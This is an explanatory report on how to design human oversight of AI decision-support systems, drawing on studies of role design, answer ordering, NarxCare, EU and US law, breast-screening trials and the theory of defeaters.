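The choice of role depends on which errors the AI and the person each make. A recommender suits cases where the AI is clearly more accurate, or where the person can tell its good answers from its bad ones. A check after the decision suits people who are usually right but sometimes overlook something simple, such as a dangerous combination of drugs, because it takes them little time. An analyser makes sense when the conclusion depends on things the system has no data about, such as what the patient wants.

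Triage needs its own safeguard because people review only the cases the system refers to them. If a bank's fraud system passes a few suspicious payments to investigators and lets the rest through, the investigators will see its false alarms but never its misses. The bank can find some of the misses by mixing a random sample of the other payments into the investigators' queue. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that sampling finds errors only after they may have done harm and doesn't protect people outside the sample. It recommends reviewing more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

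A system's interface can also give it a different role from the one in the specification. A product that a hospital buys as an analyser will work as a recommender if it displays a large red risk score above the evidence.

### Who sees what first

If the person records a view before the AI's output appears, the output can't anchor that view. The organisation also gets the record it needs to distinguish good overrides from bad ones. The EDPS suggests this order for tasks that are not time-sensitive. But if the person only has to tick a box to reveal the answer, they may tick it carelessly. Asking for a leading diagnosis and the finding that best supports it takes longer but makes a token answer harder to give.

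The same choice arises when two people check a decision, an arrangement the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle. If the second person sees the first one's decision, she can examine the reasoning but may repeat its mistakes. If they decide separately, neither influences the other, but someone has to resolve their disagreements.

Forms of deliberate friction include a delay before the AI's answer appears, a request for a reason, and a question about the case. Some airport scanners use a stronger version called Threat Image Projection. The scanner inserts realistic pictures of weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether they spotted them. A hospital could do something similar with old cases in which the AI was wrong, as long as it kept them well away from the treatment of real patients.

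Friction can easily push people towards the AI's answer. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it takes a written explanation, a busy person has a reason to accept. Only people who disagree have to do this extra work, even though asking for a reason may look like a way to encourage thought. A fairer design would ask for a reason in a random sample of all decisions, or whenever someone's final decision differs from their first view, in either direction.

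### Responses, time and authority

Most professional decisions need more options than "accept" and "reject". A doctor may want to change part of a recommendation, wait for a test result or ask a colleague. She may also want to record that the score is unreliable for this patient, which is different from recording that the patient is healthy. The first is an undercutting defeater, and the second may rest on a rebutting one. If the software has one override button for both, its developers will struggle to learn from the overrides.

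A permitted response is of little use to people whose working conditions keep them from choosing it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

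This case comes from a list of what amounts to twelve wrong assumptions about human oversight. Two concern the technology: that a system will operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and that it will hand over to a human when a case is unusual. Three are about the people, who supposedly know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions. The other seven concern the combination. They are that

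- automation doesn't influence human judgement,
- a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it,
- the human has the authority to decide,
- people and machines together do better,
- the human has the tools to override the system,
- explanations improve oversight, and
- oversight can make up for the system's defects.

For each assumption on the list, a team can ask which sentence of its specification would make that assumption true. "The nurse reviews all alerts" makes none of them true. If a ward gets 40 alerts per shift and a proper review takes five minutes, the nurses need three hours and twenty minutes to review them all. Unless the specification lists other work they can drop, they will only have time to glance at each alert.

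Operators' intentions also depend partly on management. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to compare tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and to produce debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many sent notices out without reviewing them properly. The EDPS concludes that operators can use their authority only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system.

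### NarxCare

American doctors who use NarxCare have this authority on paper. NarxCare, owned by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss), calculates risk scores from state databases of controlled-drug prescriptions. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of the 54 American prescription-monitoring programmes have adopted it. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, the company says its tools should never replace a physician's decision.

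The best-known case of the pet problem comes from WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021). Kathryn, a 32-year-old student in Michigan, went to hospital in July 2020 with severe pain from endometriosis. On her fourth day there, a staff member told her she would get no more opioids, mentioned the high scores in her chart and suggested she needed help unrelated to pain. About two weeks later, her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report.

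Kathryn had two sick dogs, for which vets had prescribed opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates. Such prescriptions go under the owner's name, so she may have looked like someone collecting drugs from many doctors. Kathryn herself inferred that the dogs' prescriptions had raised her score, but she also took a benzodiazepine, which is a known risk in combination with opioids. Appriss replied that pets' prescriptions very rarely have this effect, and WIRED could not check this because the formula is secret. The case shows how an error could arise but not how often it does. Even a rare error needs a remedy, and Kathryn was still trying to clear her record when the article appeared.

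The claim about overprescribers, which Buijsman and colleagues take from Pozzi's *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), also needs some qualification, because the journalists describe a less direct mechanism. Most states require doctors to consult the prescription database or risk losing their licence. Doctors may also face prosecution if they prescribe more than their peers, or prescribe to patients whom an algorithm rates as high-risk. Other companies sell software that searches for suspicious prescribers. One of them, Qlarant, told KFF Health News that people make the final decision about what to do with its results. Bamboo Health gives much the same assurance about patients.

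NarxCare can influence doctors even if nobody records when they go against its scores. A doctor who refuses opioids to a patient who needs them mostly harms the patient, but if she prescribes them to someone with a high score, she may have to defend herself in court. Lesly Pompy, a pain specialist in Michigan, lost his licence after a raid on his practice and faced criminal charges. A jury acquitted him of all charges, but he was still trying to get his licence back when KFF Health News interviewed him. He believes that such data systems played a part in the case.

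It is unclear how well the scores work. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, rebuilt the system from its technical specifications and tested it on prescription and insurance data. Their models' precision, the share of flagged patients who were correctly flagged, was 1% to 32%, compared with a reported benchmark of 75%. The real product may do better than these reconstructions. KFF Health News mentions a peer-reviewed study that found the Narx Score potentially useful for initial screening. In 2023 a policy group asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take NarxCare off the market, but the agency rejected the petition on procedural grounds, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*.

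Several changes beyond what the doctor sees on screen would help more than another sentence saying that the final decision is hers. The databases could mark veterinary prescriptions or leave them out, which would remove the error at its source. Patients could have a right to see and correct the record. Medical boards and prosecutors could agree that a documented clinical reason for departing from a score counts in the doctor's favour.

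### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including credit scoring and many medical devices that use AI. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

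These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Article 14 leaves the choice of mechanism largely to the organisations. Lehle and Kaesmayr offer their junctures as one way to comply with it but don't claim that these alone would be enough.

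Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these affect them significantly, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court rejected the argument that the agency only supplied a score and the bank made the decision.

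After this ruling, a bank can't settle the matter by writing that its loan officers have the final say, because it also matters how much they rely on the score. The EDPS gives similar advice on practical grounds, without interpreting the law. It advises organisations to treat a system as if it were making the decisions when people rely heavily on its recommendations. One of its examples is VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't prove over-reliance, since careful officers would also often agree with an accurate system.

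American law addresses the human role indirectly, through its rules on which software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains how it applies the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), published on 6 January and re-issued on 29 January. The FDA will now be more lenient towards some products that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The blog Docnotes (2026) points out that software that detects sepsis from real-time data is still a regulated device.

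The exemption assumes that a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it, which is close to one of the twelve assumptions on the EDPS's list. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients and were less accurate when the system gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. The EDPS still recommends explainable systems, but a product could meet the FDA's condition without making doctors any better at spotting its errors.

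### A specification for a sepsis alert

The following specification is for an invented hospital. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real hospital would take them from its own treatment protocols and staffing.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the human role | Find cases the system misses, judge whether an alert is right, and choose a treatment that fits the patient's wishes |
| Scope | Adults on general wards; not maternity or intensive care |
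| Steps that stay human | A committee of doctors, nurses and patients sets the alert threshold; the doctor agrees on the aims of treatment with the patient or family |
| AI's role | Second reader: calculates a risk score after each round of observations and proposes no treatment |
| Nurse's task | Records vital signs and answers "Could this be sepsis?" before seeing the score |
| Rule for disagreement | Either a yes from the nurse or a score above the threshold calls the doctor |
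| What the doctor sees first | The patient, the nurse's notes and the test results; the score appears once the doctor has entered a provisional view |
| Emergencies | If the patient is unstable, the doctor treats at once and skips the provisional view |
| Evidence shown with the score | Age of each test result, missing values, and any reason why the patient is outside the system's scope |
| Permitted responses | Treat for sepsis; order tests and set a time to reassess; record another cause; call a senior doctor; mark the score as unreliable and say why |
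| Time | The doctor arrives within 30 minutes and has 15 minutes per call; a second doctor takes over when calls pile up |
| Authority | The doctor has the final say, and a nurse who disagrees can call a senior doctor; the hospital sets no target for agreement with the system |
| Records | Both first answers, the doctor's provisional view, the final decision and the outcome |
| If the system fails | Nurses continue to answer their question, and a yes still calls the doctor |
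| Review | Each month, doctors examine every missed case and a sample of patients whom neither the nurse nor the system flagged |

Putting the question to the nurse provides a human answer without delaying treatment, because nurses take the vital signs anyway. That answer is only partly independent of the system's, since both are based on the same vital signs. The nurse's training should therefore emphasise what the system has no data on, such as new confusion, mottled skin or a daughter's report that her mother isn't herself.

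The doctor's first view is even less independent because, although she doesn't see the score, she knows that someone or something has raised an alarm. The hospital accepts this because hiding the alarm would defeat its purpose.

Calling the doctor whenever either the nurse or the system flags a patient also takes a lot of time. Suppose nurses flag 10 patients a day and the system flags 20, with 5 flagged by both. The doctors then get 25 calls a day, which take six and a quarter hours at 15 minutes each. If the hospital can't provide those hours, the committee has to raise the threshold and accept more missed cases, or give up the independent check. The committee should make that choice openly, because otherwise tired doctors will make it themselves at night.

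The row on authority depends on people who never see the alert. If a patient dies after a doctor goes against the score, the hospital's lawyers and insurers may treat the score as evidence against her, and her colleagues will then learn to follow it. The people who investigate such deaths should therefore agree in advance to judge her decision by what she could have known at the time, and they should sign the specification too.

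## How different roles have performed in experiments and clinics

Researchers have tested different roles for AI in experiments and in clinical trials. In experiments, they give people the same cases, vary what the AI does and see who follows its mistakes. In clinical trials, they add an AI to a working service and count the cases of disease that doctors find with it. Trials come closer to what matters to patients, but most measure whether decisions improved, not whether doctors still judged for themselves.

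### Recommender, analyser and devil's advocate

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of roles, gave 140 people recruited online a deliberately simple task, sorting 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's contribution and then answered again. As recommender, the AI named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. As analyser, it highlighted such words for every category and marked two categories as likely without choosing between them. As devil's advocate, it showed only the words that counted against the participant's answer, even when the AI's own prediction matched that answer. The AI was right 90% of the time for some participants and 65% of the time for others. People working alone were right about 80% of the time.

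People were most accurate when the better AI acted as recommender and when the weaker one acted as analyser, though the analyser's lead was statistically significant only over the devil's advocate. The devil's advocate tended to reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, and participants were reluctant to keep using it.

This pattern fits the arithmetic of human checks, in which doubting an AI does more harm as the AI gets better. A role chosen for a weak system may therefore become the wrong one after an upgrade. But each condition had only a little over 20 people, and sorting news items is very different from diagnosing a patient. The measure of over-reliance was also crude, because it counted every wrong final answer on an item the AI had got wrong, even when the participant picked a different wrong category from the AI's.

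### An AI that criticises the person's reasoning

Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built an AI that examines a person's reasons for a conclusion, whereas a devil's advocate attacks the conclusion without knowing how the person reached it. Participants predicted whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price, using eight features such as living area and kitchen quality. They gave an answer, selected the features that supported it and stated how confident they were.

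The AI then looked for three kinds of fault in this argument: an important feature the person had left out, a feature that did not support the answer, and a different answer that the evidence might favour. For each fault, it began with a question, such as how the person's confidence would change if they also considered the age of the house. It then gave its own estimate and showed what had happened with similar houses in its training data. It never revealed which price category it would have chosen.

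The study compared this critic with a recommender, an analyser and no AI, using 402 participants. People ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong predictions 67% of the time with the recommender and 54% with the critic, whose predictions they could not see. But they also failed to match more of the correct predictions, 28% with the critic compared with 20% with the recommender. They found the critic more mentally demanding, and 75 of the 102 users who gave a usable answer said they would have preferred a plain recommendation.

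People who used the recommender or the analyser were more accurate than people working alone. Accuracy with the critic did not differ significantly from accuracy in any other condition. Tian and colleagues also tested whether people got better at the task itself, and found that no kind of AI help had a significant effect.

People over-relied less on the critic but were no more accurate, because the AI was right on eight of the ten tasks on which it helped. By the published rates, the average person followed about 0.25 fewer wrong predictions with the critic than with the recommender, but also about 0.63 fewer right ones. If these effects stayed the same with other systems, the critic would produce more correct answers than the recommender only where the AI was right less than about 62% of the time. This estimate favours the critic, because it assumes that everyone who avoided the AI's error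 found the right answer.

The critic reduced over-reliance only among participants who knew something about property markets, had a degree or were very familiar with AI. Professionals might therefore benefit more than the average participant did, though the study included too few experts to test this.

Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tried a similar idea with investment decisions. In their study, 21 people managed a simulated portfolio of funds for a cautious 40-year-old investor. One AI recommended funds, while the other asked participants to write down what they planned to buy or sell and why, then inserted comments into their text.

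Participants spent about 17 minutes on the task with the commenting AI and 9 minutes with the recommender. They looked up details of about 20 of the 31 funds with the commenting AI, compared with 13 with the recommender. With the recommender, 45% of their trades came from its suggestions, while 23% of their trades with the commenting AI had not been in their original plan. One participant had followed the recommender "without thinking too much about it", though another felt they had reflected more with the recommender.

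Looking up more funds is fairly direct evidence of active judgement, and most studies have no comparable evidence. But the commenting AI may have contributed little to this, because people had to write their plan before it did anything, and a bank could get the same effect with a blank form. Some participants also read the comments mainly for confirmation that they were right. The resulting portfolios differed only slightly in how well they spread risk, and Reicherts and colleagues had so few participants that they did not test whether any of the differences were due to chance.

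### Cues for treating sepsis

Intensive care doctors often have to choose between treatments when there is no agreed right answer. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how separate pieces of AI-generated information affect such choices. After accompanying six intensive care teams on their rounds, they asked 25 doctors specialising in the field to think aloud while deciding how to treat four real sepsis patients from a database. In three of the cases, each doctor had an AI display that might show unusual features of the patient, a risk score, what other doctors had done for similar patients, or a recommended plan.

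Mentioning an option changed what doctors considered. In one case, a man in his seventies may have had too much fluid in his body. Of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, 12 considered using them and 9 of those did. Only 1 of the 6 doctors without a display considered them. An AI in the analyser role can therefore influence a decision through the options it lists, even if it recommends none of them.

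In another case, the display flagged a history of heart-valve disease, which would be a reason to give less fluid. A recent heart scan, recorded in the notes, had found no current valve disease. The flag prompted four of the five doctors who saw it to look for further evidence, and they concluded that the old problem had resolved and the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without an AI chose to give more than a litre.

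Other cues did less to encourage independent thought. Listing the features a patient shared with similar patients had no visible effect. Some doctors abandoned their planned treatment when they learned that few colleagues had chosen it, but they may only have been deferring to other doctors instead of a machine.

Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any of these decisions were better for the patient. Only five or six doctors saw each display for a given case, and having to think aloud may have made all of them more careful than usual. But the method shows how a doctor arrived at a decision, which a count of correct answers does not. Some doctors also said they would want to see the unusual features only after forming their own impression of the patient.

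### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Seeing a wrong answer first can greatly reduce accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The review reports that the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong, so the results show how strong the effect can be but don't measure how often it harms patients.

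*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are less likely to be misled by an AI if they answer before seeing its recommendation. Yan randomly divided 240 student teachers in China into three groups. They all read descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI's recommendation and could then change their answers, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading.

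When the recommendation was misleading, people who answered before seeing it were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw it first. Those who saw the misleading advice first also did worse than people without AI, while those who answered first did not. When the recommendation was good, people who answered first scored 65.2% and those who saw it first scored 66.2%. That difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out that answering first lowers accuracy here.

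An organisation's gain from having people answer first depends on how often its system is wrong. If only one recommendation in ten were misleading and the four accuracy rates stayed the same, people who answered first would be right 64.0% of the time and the others 63.3%. Answering first would then hardly change average accuracy, but it would still be worthwhile if the errors it prevented were especially serious.

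This protection may make experts less willing to change their minds. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image, and eight saw them only after giving a provisional answer. The AI was more accurate than either group.

The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings that experts usually agree about, they were correct 94% of the time when the AI was right and 66% when it was wrong, compared with 96% and 62% for the other group. Those who answered first changed only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first did not lengthen the task, and overall accuracy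 was almost the same in both groups.

A person who gives a first answer therefore needs a rule for disagreements, even when they also make the final decision. The rule could require them to look again at the disputed part of the image, for example, or it could send the case to a colleague.

The results are different again for doctors working with a language model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with the doctor's. Doctors who consulted the model first scored 85%. Those who consulted it second scored 75% beforehand and 82% afterwards. The two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, however, doctors who consulted the model first scored significantly higher than the second group, by about nine percentage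 points. Neither group did better than the model alone.

In the same trial, doctors who answered before using the model pasted their answers into it along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but it often failed to do so. In 48% of a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list, compared with 3% of cases when the model had not seen a doctor's answer. An instruction is therefore not enough to make a language model a second reader, and the software has to withhold the doctor's answer until the model has produced its own.

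In emergencies, people may decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI displays on urgent decisions, such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion, under a countdown. In 134 of 408 decisions, participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. A recommendation they never saw could neither help nor mislead them, so a trial that counts such decisions as AI-assisted will underestimate how much recommendations help and how much they mislead.

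Patients may have their own reasons to prefer that the doctor judges first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about a consultation reacted badly to a doctor's use of diagnostic AI, but not if the doctor had made an independent assessment first. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less than their trust did.

### Three designs for breast screening

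The largest body of evidence from real clinics comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and if either finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses whether to recall the woman for further tests. Three large studies added an AI at different points in this process.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, used AI as an independent reader. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* reports that Dembrower and colleagues first estimated from old mammograms that AI could halve radiologists' work, then began a study of women attending screening. Two radiologists and the AI each read every mammogram. If any of the three flagged a case, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that about 55,000 women took part.

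Because all the women had all three readings, the researchers could work out which cancers each pair of readers would have caught. The review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist and the AI would have found 261, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The AI could therefore replace one of the two radiologists without missing more cancers overall. But the trial did not test how a radiologist would behave as the only human reader, because everyone in it knew that a second person was also reading the images. The result also depended on later human judgement, since a cancer flagged by the AI alone counted only if the radiologists agreed to recall the woman.

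The German PRAIM study used AI both before and after the radiologist's reading. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data on 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's list of cases. It showed nothing about the others until the radiologist had read them. If she judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the area and prompted her to reconsider. As usual, two radiologists read each mammogram, and one or both of them could use the AI.

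With AI, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and without it, 5.7. It recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In the AI group, the software rated 3,959 mammograms suspicious enough for an alert. It showed the alert for 2,233, and radiologists accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in that group. The other radiologist would probably have found some of these cancers anyway.

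These comparisons depend on statistical adjustment, because the radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram. They used it more often on mammograms it had labelled normal. Before adjustment, the programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and it recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's label and for which radiologists had read the images. Several checks supported their results, including a test for an effect where there should have been none. But the finding that AI did not increase recalls is less certain than it would be if AI use had been assigned at random.

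MASAI, another Swedish trial, did assign women at random. Its AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. Among the first 80,033 women, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for ordinary double reading. The recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Radiologists did 44% less reading with AI.

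| Study | When the AI contributes | Comparison | Cancers per 1,000 women, with AI and without | Effect on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | At the same time as the radiologists, but separately | Different pairs of readers for the same women | 4.7 and 4.5 | Could replace one of the two readers |
| PRAIM | Before the reading with a "normal" label, and after it with an alert | Radiologists chose when to use the AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | Two readers remained, but spent less time on mammograms labelled normal |
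| MASAI, first results | Before the reading with a score, and during it with marks on the image | Random assignment | 6.1 and 5.1 | 44% less |

The studies differed in country, age group and software, so their detection rates do not show which design is best. Finding more cancers also does not always help patients, since some would never have caused harm. In PRAIM, most of the increase came from an early form that had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The detection rate for this form rose by 68%, while the rate for invasive cancer rose by 8%, an increase that could be due to chance.

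Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test, because screening missed many of them. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) reported the full MASAI results, for about 106,000 women, in "Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...". Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Of the three studies, MASAI therefore gives the strongest evidence that an AI can take over much of the reading without making screening less effective.

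### What the radiologists did with the AI's output

None of these detection rates measure whether the radiologists kept using their own judgement. If an AI is good enough, a programme can find more cancers even while its doctors look less carefully and lose some of their skill. Studies of colonoscopy suggest that this loss of skill can happen. PRAIM comes closest to measuring whether radiologists kept using their own judgement, because it recorded what they did when the AI contradicted them.

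The radiologists accepted 48% of the safety-net alerts, so they neither followed the AI automatically nor ignored it. About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. To judge whether they were right to dismiss the alerts for the other 1,156 women, we would also need to know how many of those women turned out to have cancer.

Their disagreements in the other direction were much less productive. Radiologists sent 8,032 mammograms to a group discussion although the AI had labelled them normal. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 women recalled. Among women recalled after an accepted alert, more than one in three had cancer. (Not all of the 8,032 cases were overrides, since some probably came from a second radiologist who had not seen the label.)

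Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI labelled normal. The programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI, and recalled 15% fewer women, but it would have missed those 20 cancers. The screening programme has to decide, as a question of values, whether finding them justifies recalling almost 1,900 healthy women.

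Reading times are harder to interpret. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram labelled normal, 30 seconds on one without a label and 99 seconds on one with an alert. They may have been using their time sensibly, since most mammograms labelled normal are easy, or they may have relaxed because of the label. The researchers could not measure reading times in the group without AI, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

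The two parts of the PRAIM design put different demands on judgement. The alert comes after the radiologist has reached a conclusion, and it appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations. The "normal" label appears before the reading and applies to most examinations. If the label makes radiologists less careful, a programme could hide it until after the reading and keep the alert, but would lose much of the time the label saves.

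### Language models that check notes or take histories

Developers have begun to give language models similarly specific roles. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible errors. It shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious the problem seems, and the clinician decides what to do. Like PRAIM's safety net, it checks work a person has already done.

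*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found relative reductions of 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Part of these reductions may reflect better notes rather than better care, because the tool also warns about gaps in the notes and the reviewers saw only the records.

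The design requires clinicians to form a view before the AI comments, which should keep them in practice. But a lower error rate doesn't show that they stayed in practice, because clinicians could get the same result by writing a careless first version and correcting whatever the AI marked red. To tell the difference, Penda would need to track the quality of first versions over time and check what clinicians do when a warning is mistaken.

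Google's g-AMIE starts the consultation by interviewing the patient by text, but it does not give individual medical advice. It then sends a doctor a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a draft plan, which the doctor can edit before deciding what to tell the patient. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) compared it in 60 simulated consultations with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors working under the same restriction. The supervising doctors' final decisions were better when g-AMIE had taken the history than when the clinicians had.

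This arrangement gives the doctor the final say but makes her more dependent on the AI than a recommender usually would. The AI gives her both a conclusion and the evidence for it, and it chose the questions that produced that evidence. If it failed to ask about a recent journey or a family illness, she may not be able to tell from the summary. A hospital could reduce this dependence by showing her the conversation before she sees the proposed diagnosis and by letting her ask the patient further questions.

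Some researchers have started to measure agreement with wrong suggestions as a safety outcome. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised study of an AI that displays possible diagnoses throughout a consultation. Besides accuracy, the study measures how often the doctor's leading diagnosis matches an incorrect one that the AI rated as highly likely. A misleading case can lead both the doctor and the AI to the same mistake, so a match does not prove that the doctor followed the AI. Researchers can estimate the AI's influence by giving the same cases to doctors who do not see its suggestions and comparing how often the two groups make that mistake.

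## Finding the information that would defeat a recommendation

A role specification can give a doctor the time and authority to reject a recommendation, but she also needs to know when to reject it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose that designers work out in advance how a system can go wrong and what information would reveal each kind of error in a particular case. Their method relies on distinguishing rebutting from undercutting defeaters, because they call for different actions.

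### The definitions

The philosopher John Pollock, who drew this distinction, illustrated undercutting with an object that looks red but is lit by red light. Kelp points out in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat* that learning about the light leaves the object's colour an open question. The object may well be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take their formal definitions from another philosopher, Matthew Kotzen. Let H be the conclusion a system supports (such as "this patient has sepsis"), E the system's output and D some further information. D is a rebutting defeater if

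p(H | E, D) < p(H | E) and p(H | D) < p(H)

In words, D makes the conclusion less likely when added to the system's output, and it also does so on its own. D is an undercutting defeater if it reduces the support that E gives to H:

log [p(E | H, D) / p(E | not H, D)] < log [p(E | H) / p(E | not H)]

The fraction on each side is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the output is when the conclusion is true than when it is false. An output with a ratio of 1 gives no evidence for or against the conclusion, and the logarithm of its ratio is zero. One piece of information can meet both definitions.

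Other authors label the two kinds differently, and "undermining" causes the most confusion. *Problems for Credulism* uses it for evidence that a source is unreliable, such as learning that a man who called a pet a bird was only guessing. Buijsman and colleagues (2025) also use it this way, departing from the 2022 labels. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) follows argumentation theory, the formal study of how arguments attack and support each other, where undermining means attacking a premise. The 2022 labels are the safer choice because they match the usual ones in philosophy.

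### A sepsis alert in numbers

Suppose that 10% of the patients on a ward have sepsis, and that a system alerts for 80% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio of an alert is 8. Out of 1,000 patients, the system alerts for 80 with sepsis and 90 without, so a patient with an alert has a 47% chance of sepsis.

Now suppose the patient is so unlike those in the training data that, for such patients, the system detects only 60% of sepsis cases and correctly clears only 60% of people without sepsis. The likelihood ratio falls to 60/40, or 1.5, and the chance of sepsis after an alert is 14%. The patient's unusualness is an undercutting defeater because it makes the alert almost uninformative without in itself being evidence for or against sepsis.

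For another patient, of the ordinary kind, an independent test gives a reassuring result with a likelihood ratio of 0.2, meaning the result is a fifth as likely in people with sepsis as in people without it. On its own, this result would lower the chance of sepsis from 10% to 2%. Together with the alert, it lowers the chance from 47% to 15%. The result is a rebutting defeater because it is evidence against sepsis that leaves the alert's likelihood ratio at 8.

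The two patients now have almost the same chance of sepsis, but their doctors should do different things next. Having the system score each patient again an hour later would show why.

| Patient | Chance of sepsis now | After a second alert | If the second score gives no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, no defeater | 47% | 88% | 16% |
| Alert undercut by the patient's unusualness | 14% | 20% | 10% |
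| Alert rebutted by the test | 15% | 59% | 4% |

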